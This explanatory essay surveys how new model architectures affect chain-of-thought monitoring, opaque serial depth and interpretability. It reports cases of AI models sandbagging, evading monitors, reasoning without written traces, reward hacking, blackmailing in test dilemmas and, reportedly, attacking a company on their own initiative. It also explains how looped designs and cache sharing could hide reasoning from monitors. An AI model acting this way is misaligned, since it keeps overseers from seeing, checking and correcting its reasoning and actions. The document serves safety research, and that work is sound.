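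Hao and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on logic puzzles that require finding a path through a network of facts. Coconut was more accurate than the same model trained to write out its steps, which often invented links. A single hidden thought could represent several possible next steps at once, so the model could delay choosing between them. That kind of search suits these puzzles, and a result from GPT-2 is weak evidence of how a large model would do on ordinary work.

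Each hidden thought passes through the whole model, so it requires the same full read of the weights as a written token. Coconut saves time only if it needs fewer steps than written reasoning.

Training is the larger problem. Each hidden thought depends on the one before, so training with *n* thoughts takes *n* + 1 passes in sequence. This is manageable for six thoughts, but feeding a hidden state forward at every token of a 4,096-token text would take 4,096 passes in a row, the same problem that made recurrent networks slow to train. This is the main hardware reason developers have kept such feedback out of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from ordinary text.

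### Sending words and hidden states together

Wang and colleagues' full-bandwidth transformer keeps the written token and sends the hidden state along with it. If *e* is the embedding of the token just written and *h* is the hidden state that produced it, the next input is

*W*₁*h* ⊙ σ(*W*₂*e*)

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are learned matrices, σ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The token thus controls how much of each part of the hidden state gets through. This adds two matrix multiplications per token, less than 1% of the decoding work, and leaves the size of the cache unchanged.

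Wang and colleagues avoid sequential training by approximating the feedback. After an ordinary first pass over the text, a second pass gives each position the hidden state that the first pass calculated for the previous position, so the chip can still process all the positions together. A third pass repeats this with the updated states. Danieli and colleagues used a similar method to train recurrent networks in parallel, and about three passes were enough in both cases.

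Most of the training can use a single pass. In one schedule, 75% of batches used one pass, 22% used two and 3% used three, for a total of 1.28 times the usual computation. Without the three-pass batches, the model became unstable when the feedback continued for longer than in training.

A feedback model with a billion weights, trained on 400 billion tokens with this schedule, solved 71.0% of GSM8K problems after instruction tuning (further training to follow requests). A conventional model trained on the same number of tokens solved 68.4%, and one trained on a trillion tokens solved 70.1%. On a programming test, the feedback model beat the conventional model trained on 400 billion tokens but not the one trained on a trillion. These gains are modest, but they require almost no extra computation at inference. Before instruction tuning, the feedback model also tended to write shorter solutions.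 This effect weakened after it trained on written examples, perhaps because it learned from them to spell everything out again.

The hardware case is strongest for this design among those discussed here. It keeps the written reasoning but lets the model carry a second line of reasoning alongside the text.

### Refining many words at once

A text diffusion model starts with a block of blanks and fills them in over several passes. On each pass it predicts every missing word, keeps the predictions it is most confident about and predicts the others again on the next pass. Some versions can also revise words they have already filled in. Geiping and colleagues note that looped models look much like diffusion models, since both improve a draft step by step. A diffusion model's drafts, unlike a looped model's, are at least partly text.

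Diffusion suits a chip with idle arithmetic units. If the 70-billion-weight model writes 256 tokens for one user on an H100, one token at a time, it reads its weights 256 times, which takes 5.4 seconds. A diffusion model of the same size that needs 32 passes would read its weights 32 times, which takes about 0.7 seconds. Each pass does the arithmetic for all 256 tokens, which takes 18 ms and fits within the 21 ms needed to read the weights.

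But the diffusion model does 32 times as much arithmetic in total. It already uses most of the chip for one user, whereas the conventional model can serve more users with each read. On these figures, and ignoring the caches, the conventional model produces more total text once it serves ten or more users at once. Diffusion is therefore more attractive for a robot or a customer who needs a fast response than for a data centre serving many users.

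Caching is also harder because words in a block can depend on later words that are still changing, so the model can't store final keys and values until the block is finished. A common compromise is to write one block at a time and cache each finished block. Training is still parallel because the developer can blank out words in a known text and have the model restore them in one pass.

### Does reinforcement learning remove the training penalty?

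People who expect a move to hidden reasoning argue that the slowdown from sequential pretraining should matter less as developers spend more of their computation on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model already has to write its attempts at a problem one token at a time, so feeding hidden states forward adds almost no delay. A developer could even pretrain an ordinary transformer and add the feedback afterwards.

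This is right about generating the attempts, but learning from them is a separate step. An ordinary transformer calculates the probability of every token in a finished attempt in one parallel pass. Wang and colleagues explain that a model with hidden feedback must recalculate its hidden states one token at a time if its weights have changed since the attempt. Learning exactly how each state affected the later ones also requires sending the error signal back through all those steps.

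Wang and colleagues suggest two ways round this. The developer could store the hidden states from the original attempt, though these become less accurate as the weights change, or could approximate the new ones with a few parallel passes. In a test on four maths solutions averaging 420 tokens, three passes rebuilt the cache well enough that the most likely next token was the same at 99.88% of positions. The researchers have not tried either method in reinforcement learning, where small errors could build up over much longer attempts.

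Purely hidden thoughts are also harder to train with reinforcement learning, which needs varied attempts at the same problem. A conventional model gets that variety by choosing its tokens partly at random. Coconut's thoughts involve no random choice, so every attempt would start with the same hidden reasoning unless the developer added noise. The full-bandwidth transformer avoids this problem because it still picks a token at each step.

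The looped models offer only indirect evidence, because they loop within each token, which does not make pretraining sequential across the text. Reinforcement learning did not significantly improve Ouro. One reason was that Ouro can stop looping early on easy tokens, while the software that generates text quickly is built to run every token through the same steps. Zhu and colleagues then fixed the number of loops at four. Training ran normally but still did not improve the model, perhaps because it was small and had already been extensively fine-tuned.

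Loopie always uses two loops, and Gao and colleagues did run reinforcement learning on it, first on mathematics and then on programming. The finished model scored 83.75% on a 2025 mathematics competition, the same as a conventional reasoning model with 30 billion weights. But it still wrote its reasoning down. During training, Gao and colleagues had to raise the limit on its answers from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens because too many were being cut off.

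## What would such models do to the monitoring of chains of thought?

Developers check a reasoning model partly by reading its chain of thought. If a model does more of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of text, they have less to read. How much less depends on design details such as whether hidden reasoning can continue from one token to the next.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

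*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) makes the standard case for monitoring chains of thought. An automated monitor, often another language model, reads the chain of thought and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer one or examine it more closely.

The argument depends on the fact that a transformer's lower layers can use a result from the top of the model only after the model has written it as a token. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, each of which needs the previous step's result and at least one layer. A model with 80 layers can do at most 80 steps before it has to write something down, so it must write out intermediate results at least twice.

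People can usually understand a model's chain of thought because the model learned to write by imitating people. Reinforcement learning in its purest form rewards only the final answer, so it doesn't directly push the model to make its reasoning look innocent. Models that cheated on tasks have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

Models also tend to write down reasoning that they could have done silently. This habit helps monitors catch misbehaviour on easier tasks, but it is less dependable than a need to write the reasoning down, because training could remove it.

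Even on hard tasks, the argument guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, and the incriminating part may be missing. It doesn't apply to harmful actions that take little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues also warned that designs such as Coconut and Huginn might not need to write out any of their reasoning.

In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened, according to Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*).

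### Measuring hidden depth

Counting layers is a rough way to measure how much a model can do between tokens, because layers in some designs can do much more work than in others. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts elementary steps instead. It treats the model as a circuit of small gates. Each gate combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output.

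Many circuits can compute the same function, so the depth of a network *f* is the depth of its shallowest circuit:

Depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* of (max over paths *P* in *C* of the length of *P*)

The number of gates can grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of weights. Without that limit, a huge lookup table would count as a shallow circuit for almost any problem.

The next step is to mark the points in the computation that people can read, such as written tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through a marked point, again using the shallowest circuit.

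Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two layers of four rectified units, and one output. Gates that run in parallel count as a single step.

| Part of the network | Steps in a row | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Multiply by a weight (1), apply the rectified unit (1) | 2 |
| Second layer | Multiply (1), add four numbers in pairs (2), apply the rectified unit (1) | 4 |
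| Output | Multiply (1), add four numbers in pairs (2) | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

Adding *n* numbers in pairs takes log₂ *n* rounds, so making a layer wider adds little depth.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, at the longest texts they accept, the same method gives upper bounds on circuit depth of 4,490 for the version with 1 billion weights, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the largest model's bound. A better-designed circuit might be shallower, but finding the shallowest one is generally intractable.

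An automatic version of the calculation gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active weights, compared with 11,268 for the 12-billion-weight Gemma. The comparison is loose, because the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers and the calculation assumed much shorter texts. Still, it suggests that the mixture-of-experts design, which chip limits have encouraged, may make hidden reasoning shallower.

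Architectures differ far more in how their depth grows. In the table, *L* is the number of layers (80 in the examples), *T* the number of tokens (131,072), *D* the width of the hidden state (8,192), and *K* the number of hidden thoughts (10,000). The examples ignore constant factors.

| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | O(*L*(log *T* + log *D*)) | 2,400 |
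| Recurrent network | O((*L* + *T*) log *D*) | 1.7 million |
| Hidden thoughts, as in Coconut | O(*LK*(log *T* + log *D*)) | 24 million |
| Unreadable memory kept between conversations | No limit set by *L*, *T* or *D* | – |

A transformer's hidden depth barely grows with the text because every path of hidden computation ends at the next written token. In a recurrent network, a path can also run from one token's hidden state to the next token's, so it can be as long as the text.

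This formula overestimates the depth of recurrent networks with linear updates, such as Mamba. A chip can merge their steps in pairs, so an equivalent circuit is only moderately deeper than a transformer's. A parallel machine can generally finish a circuit quickly only if it is shallow, so designs that train fast on graphics chips tend to have little hidden depth. For years, the demand for parallel training therefore protected chain-of-thought monitoring as a side effect. Newer methods weaken that protection because they train a recurrent model in a few approximate parallel passes, but the finished model can still run one long chain of hidden steps.

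### Redwood's version

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the user to decide which points people can read. They suggest testing whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from those points alone, or looking at what training rewarded the model for producing at those points. The first method needs a trained model, and both involve judgement.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), by Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, mostly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a stricter rule for when a model's tokens count as readable. They count only if the model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people understand, such as text or code. The developer must not have added outputs without a meaning people understand, such as hidden states or invented symbols, or modified the model to treat its tokens as a different kind of data.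 Training must also not send error signals back through the tokens. The resulting measure is called NLS depth.

A developer can work out NLS depth from the planned architecture, training recipe and deployment before training starts. The drawback is that NLS depth doesn't change with ordinary later training, even if reinforcement learning turns the model's chain of thought into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this and recommend measuring monitorability separately.

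For a standard transformer with hidden width *d* and text length *S*, NLS depth is roughly

*L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

with each logarithm rounded up. The 80-layer example comes to 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. No open reasoning model that Sheffield and colleagues examined exceeded 17,000, and they expect the depth of standard designs to double only every three to four years. Their gates can do more work than Brown-Cohen and colleagues' gates, so their figure for the smallest Gemma 3 is 1,954 instead of 4,490. Comparisons therefore make sense only within one version of the measure.

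The full-bandwidth transformer, which sends its hidden state forward along with each written token, shows why the measure separates hidden depth from total depth. Wang and colleagues say that this feedback adds no serial depth to writing an answer, apart from constant factors. An ordinary transformer that writes *T* tokens already runs through a chain of about *T* × *L* layers, because each token feeds into the next. But that chain passes through a readable token after every *L* layers, while the feedback adds a second path that can run the whole length without passing through any. For the 80-layer example, writing 10,000 tokens with feedback would raise NLS depth from 6,880 to almost 69 million, even though the model still writes readable text.

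Looping is much milder, since running the whole model twice per token only doubles its depth, about as much as standard designs gain in three or four years. Linear-attention layers also add a moderate amount of depth, and Sheffield and colleagues consider the depth these layers give Kimi-K3, a large Chinese model, somewhat concerning.

The measure can also give a false alarm. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high largely because each layer repeats a small normalising calculation many times. These calculations add 12,200 to its depth, but each one takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't do any significant hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

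### OpenAI's Astra

On September 1, 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra, used a looped transformer similar to Huginn. Kahn says the design is appealing because it costs less to run, and cites savings of 50% to 90% in computing power. The published experiments with larger looped models, such as Loopie, don't support savings of that size.

The report alarmed many safety researchers. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that if it was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Several experts worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself, since other companies might copy the technique and take it much further.

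Within hours, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the computation graph for the company's frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay published the next day, quotes his statement in full. Pachocki also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder, but for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture. Korbak and Balesni, the 2025 paper's lead authors, had joined OpenAI by then and made similar statements.

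OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) confirmed the decline. Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what it wrote there. When researchers told Astra to underperform without being noticed, monitors often missed it. In one test, Astra also wrote down less of its reasoning when researchers merely told it that a monitor would read it.

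Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. The company also reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules overall. Monitors that could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning did much better in most of the sabotage tests, though not in all the tests of deliberate underperformance.

The results were more encouraging for tasks that Astra could not do silently. While it did programming work, OpenAI asked it to secretly solve mathematics problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. A monitor with access to the full record always noticed, as Korbak and colleagues' argument predicts. Astra had become less likely to write down incriminating thoughts, but it still needed to write out long reasoning.

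Astra can do more than Sol without writing out its reasoning, which is a problem for monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute measured how difficult a competition mathematics problem each model can solve about half the time with no written reasoning. That difficulty, expressed as a length of time, rose from 3.6 minutes for Sol to 30.9 minutes for Astra. The institute warned that the increase might be inflated if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

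| Claim about Astra | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own tests | Confirmed |
| Depth within a factor of two of GPT-4 | Pachocki's statement | Stated by OpenAI, with no published calculation |
| Runs some layers more than once | The Information's report; Kahn says OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the technique | Reported, with no published design |
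| Number of loops, and how they share the cache | None | Unknown |
| Looping caused the decline | OpenAI denies that architecture was the cause; Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed | Disputed |

### What a factor of two could mean

One reply to the alarm was that looping is just another way to make a model deeper. A commentator known as thebes argued that monitoring a 32-layer model that runs twice is no harder than monitoring a 64-layer model that runs once. The essay supports this view and adds that the looped model might be slightly easier to monitor, because reusing weights limits what it can compute.

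That is reasonable for two models of equal depth, but looping also makes it easier to add depth later. Extra layers make training slower and more expensive, whereas a developer might train a looped model with a few loops and then run it with more. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers behind Redwood's measure, called this a "dial" that Pachocki's statement did not rule out. The experiments on looping are somewhat reassuring, because most of the larger models gained little or became worse after two to four loops. But Huginn could run 64 loops, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how Astra would behave with extra loops.

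Geoffrey Irving, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, doubts that limits on depth are reassuring, given the numbers involved. Experts in circuit complexity told Irving that such a limit helps only if it is very low, and Irving calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". Shallow circuits can do a lot. For example, the depth needed to multiply two numbers grows only with the logarithm of their length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite theory on the other side. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically can't solve some problems, including a standard form of planning. But these results describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they don't show whether a depth of 7,000 is enough to plan something dangerous.

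Measurements of what models can do silently are more informative. The essay cites an estimate from open models that a model needs 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of the tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning. If that held for Astra, and if a loop were as useful as extra layers, doubling the depth would extend this length about sixfold. The UK institute found that it increased about 8.6-fold from Sol to Astra. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that Sol and its recent predecessors may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. So a modest change in depth could explain much of the jump. But the estimate from open models has several confounders, loops are probably less useful than new layers, and Astra improved in many other ways at the same time.

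LatentMathBench, an independent test, is meant to isolate serial reasoning. It gives a model a random series of small calculations, each of which may depend on earlier ones, and asks for the final value with no written working. Astra could handle chains about four times as long as Sol, the next best OpenAI model, could, and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. The test's author then noticed that Astra could sometimes guess the result by statistical shortcuts, and wrote new versions that block the obvious ones. Every model scored lower on these, but Astra still led by a factor of about three. The author says that the lead alone doesn't prove anything about Astra's architecture, and a model might also learn to use the same number of layers more efficiently. But the result does show that two models of similar depth can differ greatly in how much serial work they do without writing it out.

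The same author pointed out that limiting the loops per token may not limit hidden depth. Suppose a model saves memory by overwriting old cache entries, as Huginn can. If it runs ten loops per token and has room for five entries, loop 6 overwrites the entry from loop 1. In its first loop on the next token, the model then reads the result of the previous token's loop 6. Hidden results can therefore pass from a late loop to an early one without becoming text. Each new token can lengthen this chain of hidden computation by about five loops, so after 1,000 tokens it could be about 5,000 loops long.

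Sheffield and colleagues agree that this kind of sharing makes hidden depth grow with the number of tokens. Scarce memory also favours this variant. Not all cache sharing makes hidden depth grow in this way. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, later layers reuse the cache of earlier ones, so information still moves only upwards. OpenAI has not said whether "depth" in Pachocki's statement refers to one token or to the whole answer, so it is unclear whether the statement excludes the riskier kind of sharing.

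### Reading a diffusion model's drafts

DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion version of Google's Gemma 4, is the best-studied case of a model that passes unreadable numbers between steps. Each step passes on the current draft and a list of numbers for every position. Engels, McDougall and colleagues calculated in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) that if people can't interpret those numbers, the model's opaque serial depth is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma. If people can interpret them, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the ordinary Gemma.

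The first figure assumes 48 steps, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16. To find out which figure was closer to the truth, Engels and colleagues converted the numbers at each position into word probabilities and discarded any word below 3%. The model did just as well on tests of programming, mathematics and science, so the discarded information was not essential for those tests. More than 85% of the remaining words were the final word at that position, a word that ended up nearby, or a word similar in meaning to one of these.

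Although DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought than the ordinary Gemma, it was also about as easy to monitor on a standard set of tests. This may be partly because it writes long answers in several blocks and finishes each one as ordinary text before starting the next.

But the final text doesn't always show how the model reached it. In one example, researchers asked the model to continue a number sequence and replace a certain digit with the word "Gold". It first wrote the digit, used it to calculate later numbers, and only then replaced it. A monitor would have seen that step in the drafts but not in the finished answer.

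These results depend on how DiffusionGemma builds the numbers it passes on. It averages the representations of likely words, which keeps the numbers close to language. The full-bandwidth transformer passes on its hidden state without that restriction, so the same translation might work much less well. Engels and colleagues also warn that heavy reinforcement learning could make a future model's hidden states harder to read.

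DiffusionGemma still has high hidden depth by Redwood's measure, which is applied to the design, before anyone has tried to interpret the trained model. Sheffield and colleagues predict that this kind of translation will work less well as models grow. Caution makes sense when a developer is choosing an architecture, but the direct tests are better evidence about a model that already exists.

### Training models to write more down

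Some of the recent decline in monitorability may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models to be monitorable made their chains of thought more informative, whether or not their monitorability had deteriorated. The chains of thought also reflected the models' reasoning more faithfully. The paper leaves open whether these gains would survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

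It separates three ways monitoring can fail: the text may omit the relevant information, express it unintelligibly, or state it clearly to a monitor that still draws the wrong conclusion. A better monitor can fix the last problem but can't recover information that was never written. Training can encourage a model to write that information down, which strengthens the habit that weakened in Astra. But training can't make writing necessary again once the architecture lets the model do the same reasoning without it.

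## Which other alignment methods depend on the architecture?

Monitoring a chain of thought works only while a model has to write its reasoning down. Other alignment methods rely on different features of the architecture. Methods that read a model's internal numbers generally depend on it most, and methods that train or test the model's behaviour depend on it least.

### What the reading tools assume

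Most interpretability tools start from the residual stream, which is a list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token (8,192 of them in the 80-layer example). Each layer reads the list and adds its output to the numbers already there. The list stays the same length from the first layer to the last, so researchers can look in the same place at every layer.

A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in this list by a learned weight and checks whether the total passes a threshold. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect an internal signal accompanying reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score. Researchers need labelled examples to train a probe, and the signal has to take a consistent form.

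A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a dictionary of directions *d*ᵢ and rebuilds each list *h* as

*h* ≈ Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

where almost all the strengths *a*ᵢ are zero. Researchers then read the texts that activate a direction and try to work out what it represents.

Circuit tracing tries to show how such features combine to produce an answer. One version replaces parts of the model with simpler networks and follows each feature's influence through them. This works only if researchers know every route information can take. In an ordinary transformer, information moves up through the layers, and between tokens through attention.

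Other tools turn activations into words. The J++ lens (Ayonrinde and Lindsey 2026, *Circuits Updates*) reads out the concepts a model represents at a middle layer, using a single linear map for each layer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model. One learns to describe an activation in ordinary text, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description. During an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped reveal cases where the model's activations represented that it was being tested but its written output did not mention this. Training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than true descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

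### Recurrent networks keep part of their memory elsewhere

Researchers were interpreting recurrent networks long before transformers existed. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how Jeffrey Elman tracked a small recurrent network's hidden states in 1991 as it read sentences word by word. Others in the 1990s described what such networks had learned as finite-state machines, which are simple diagrams of states and transitions. But researchers developed most current interpretability tools on transformers, and the survey treats transferring them to other designs as an open problem.

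In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Paulo, Marshall and Belrose applied three interpretability tools from transformers to the recurrent designs Mamba and RWKV, in models with up to 7 billion weights. One, the tuned lens, learns a small correction for each layer and then reads off the model's provisional next word at that layer. It worked much as it does in transformers, with predictions improving from layer to layer.

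They also tested probes on models that they had trained to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained the probes only on easy questions in prompts without Bob, then tested whether the probes could identify the right answers to hard questions in prompts with Bob. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a standard probe scored 0.76 on a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights and 0.69 on a similar transformer. A separate detector for suspicious answers did slightly worse on Mamba than on the transformer.

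Steering was often weaker. This technique finds the average difference between a model's activations when it shows a behaviour and when it doesn't, then adds that difference while the model runs. It changed the probability of any behaviour by at most about 0.15 for Mamba and 0.2 for the transformer. Paulo and colleagues could also steer by changing the recurrent memory directly, but combining the two methods added little. They did not try circuit tracing.

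These tools transferred largely because Mamba and RWKV also have a residual stream. In the more recent *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a 130-million-weight Mamba and a 70-million-weight transformer and found that only 0.02% of features diverged. In those few cases, Mamba represented unrelated oddities of syntax with the same feature, perhaps because its fixed-size memory was short of room. Both models are tiny, so this is weak evidence about large ones.

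The recurrent memory is harder to read. In Gated DeltaNet and similar layers, it is a matrix, and each token adds to it the product of a key and a value, called a write. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can treat the matrix as a list of 16,384 numbers, but each entry in the autoencoder's dictionary may then mix several writes. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) uses a dictionary whose entries have the same form as the model's writes, so each entry needs only 256 numbers.

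Young tested the dictionary by replacing one of the model's writes with the best-matching entry. At 92.4% of the positions tested in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a hybrid model with 0.8 billion weights, the replacement preserved the model's predictions better than deleting the write did. Beating deletion is a low bar, and the typical replacement still disturbed the output between 37% and 73% as much as deletion did, depending on the layer.

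The method also worked at 88.1% of positions in a small Mamba-2 model, but it did no better than chance on the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5. Young attributes this to how the autoencoder was trained, and a variant of the tool could still steer the larger model. But the match between dictionary entries and the model's real writes also weakened steadily as the models grew to 27 billion weights. So the tools that read the residual stream have transferred to recurrent models of moderate size, but the best new tool for reading their memory already has trouble at 4 billion weights. Hybrids save cache space by moving information from attention into this kind of memory.

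### Experts, loops and drafts

Mixtures of experts may be less of a problem than recurrence. The experts add their outputs to the residual stream, so a probe can still read it. Individual neurons may be readable too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that when the interpretability company Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture of experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If so few neurons matter for any one token, researchers have much less to examine. Testingthewaters is less confident that the result would hold for fully recurrent models.

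In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Goodfire's Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights are now understandable. In one example, almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image network were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. Engineers had made those changes to help deep layers learn, so a new architecture can make interpretability easier by accident.

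*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on safety tasks. Individual neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Researchers facing a new architecture could therefore start with its neurons before anyone has trained tools for it.

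Compressed caches could make circuit tracing harder. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, some layers read cache entries that each combine 128 tokens. Attention in those layers shows which block of text a layer used, but not which token in it, so researchers need further work to find the source of a trace that passes through such an entry.

Looped transformers pose a problem because the same layer does different work on each pass. *Inside the Loop* (2026) applied several standard tools to small looped models that follow a chain of up to 15 links. It trained a separate probe for each step of the chain after every pass through a layer. Huginn has only eight distinct layers, but a token normally goes through 132 layer passes, so a full set of probes would be large. If the developer later ran more loops, the extra passes would have no matching probes.

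Looping makes it easier to see what a model would have written if it had stopped early. The final layers are already trained to process the output of the repeated block, so researchers can stop after any loop and run them. But looping makes experiments that rearrange layers harder to interpret. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that fully looped models depended more on the order of their layers than related models that had grown deeper during training. A large change in the output may therefore mean only that the experiment disrupted that order.

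For diffusion models, the best evidence is still DiffusionGemma, whose internal numbers were unusually close to language and so easier to translate into words.

### Could hidden thoughts be easier to read than text?

One argument for hidden reasoning is that it would be better for interpretability in the long run. Heavy training may eventually turn written reasoning into a private code, spread over thousands of tokens that refer to one another. A model such as Coconut might pack a whole thought into one list of numbers, which a good tool could translate in isolation. Another part of the argument is that training a model to phrase its answers nicely would distort hidden thoughts less than written reasoning, because hidden thoughts look so different from the answers.

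A hidden thought can contain more than one idea, and Coconut's could hold several possible next steps. Writing tokens also makes a model express some of its results in a small vocabulary that people know, however tangled the computation behind them is.

The comparison also favors text because a model that reasons in text has hidden states too. Researchers can use the same tools on those states and check the results against the text, which they can't do when the reasoning is entirely hidden. The case for hidden thoughts would be stronger if someone showed that a tool could translate them accurately in a large model while the corresponding written reasoning had become unreadable. Coconut's tests on GPT-2 can't show this.

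The tools are also not ready to replace written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to fully explain neural networks to safety work likely to be useful within 6 to 18 months, partly because more of the models' thinking now does not appear in text. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

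This shift may help if architectures keep changing. Developers can retrain a probe for a new model fairly quickly, but much of a complete account of one architecture could become obsolete when that architecture is replaced.

### Training and testing behaviour

Training on human or AI feedback depends much less on the architecture. A person or another model judges a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The developer must be able to adjust the weights and get varied answers to compare, but doesn't need to know what any layer does.

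Training on written principles is similar. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

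They then used conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. Three million tokens of these worked about as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test. In a separate experiment, documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

All this training consists of text, and the advice conversations did not use a chain of thought. A recurrent or looped model could train on the same text, so it is reasonable to expect the method to transfer to those architectures, but the experiments used only Claude models and did not test this directly.

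Behavioural training may transfer to a new architecture more easily than the means of confirming that it worked. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score without reducing bad behaviour in separate audits, and Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly. A developer who wants to know whether training changed a model's aims, or only its behaviour in familiar situations, therefore has good reason to examine the model's internals.

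Behavioural tests need only inputs and outputs, but their results apply only if the model in use is the same as the one tested. A looped model tested with four loops may behave differently with 16. A model that keeps an unreadable memory between conversations may pass every test when new and behave differently after months of use. Testers can vary the number of loops, but they can't try every possible history.

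### Correcting a model built into a chip

When a model's weights are built into the circuit, a developer corrects a fault by adding a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. If the chip contains a fixed matrix *W*, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes with

*W* + *BA*

If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million weights. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they contain about 262,000 weights, or 0.4% as many.

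That can be enough to change behaviour considerably. Paulo and colleagues used adapters of this kind to make their models answer wrongly when "Bob" was in the prompt, but probes could still find the right answers inside the models. An adapter can change how a model uses its knowledge without removing it, and a user who could switch off the adapter would get the original model back.

Ordinary chips don't fully solve this problem either. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested seemed to hide dangerous knowledge rather than remove it. The clearer disadvantage of a fixed-weight chip is that the developer can't fully retrain the model. If an adapter fails, the developer can only filter the model's inputs and outputs, withdraw the chip or manufacture a new one.

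Monitoring could also be harder, because nobody can add a probe to a layer if the chip has no way to output that layer's activations. But the developer can still study the same weights on an ordinary GPU, and auditors gain some assurance that nobody has changed the built-in weights since they tested them.

### Weights that work on only one device

Digital chips follow instructions exactly, so any number of them can run the same weights, and the weights survive when a chip fails. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton suggested giving up these advantages to save energy and make hardware cheaper to manufacture. An analogue device could represent a unit's activity as a voltage and a weight as a conductance, then multiply and add with electric currents, as the Bell Labs resistor grid did.

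Cheap analogue parts vary, so each device would learn weights suited to its own parts. Those weights would be of little use on another device and would be lost when the original device broke. Hinton calls this "mortal computation".

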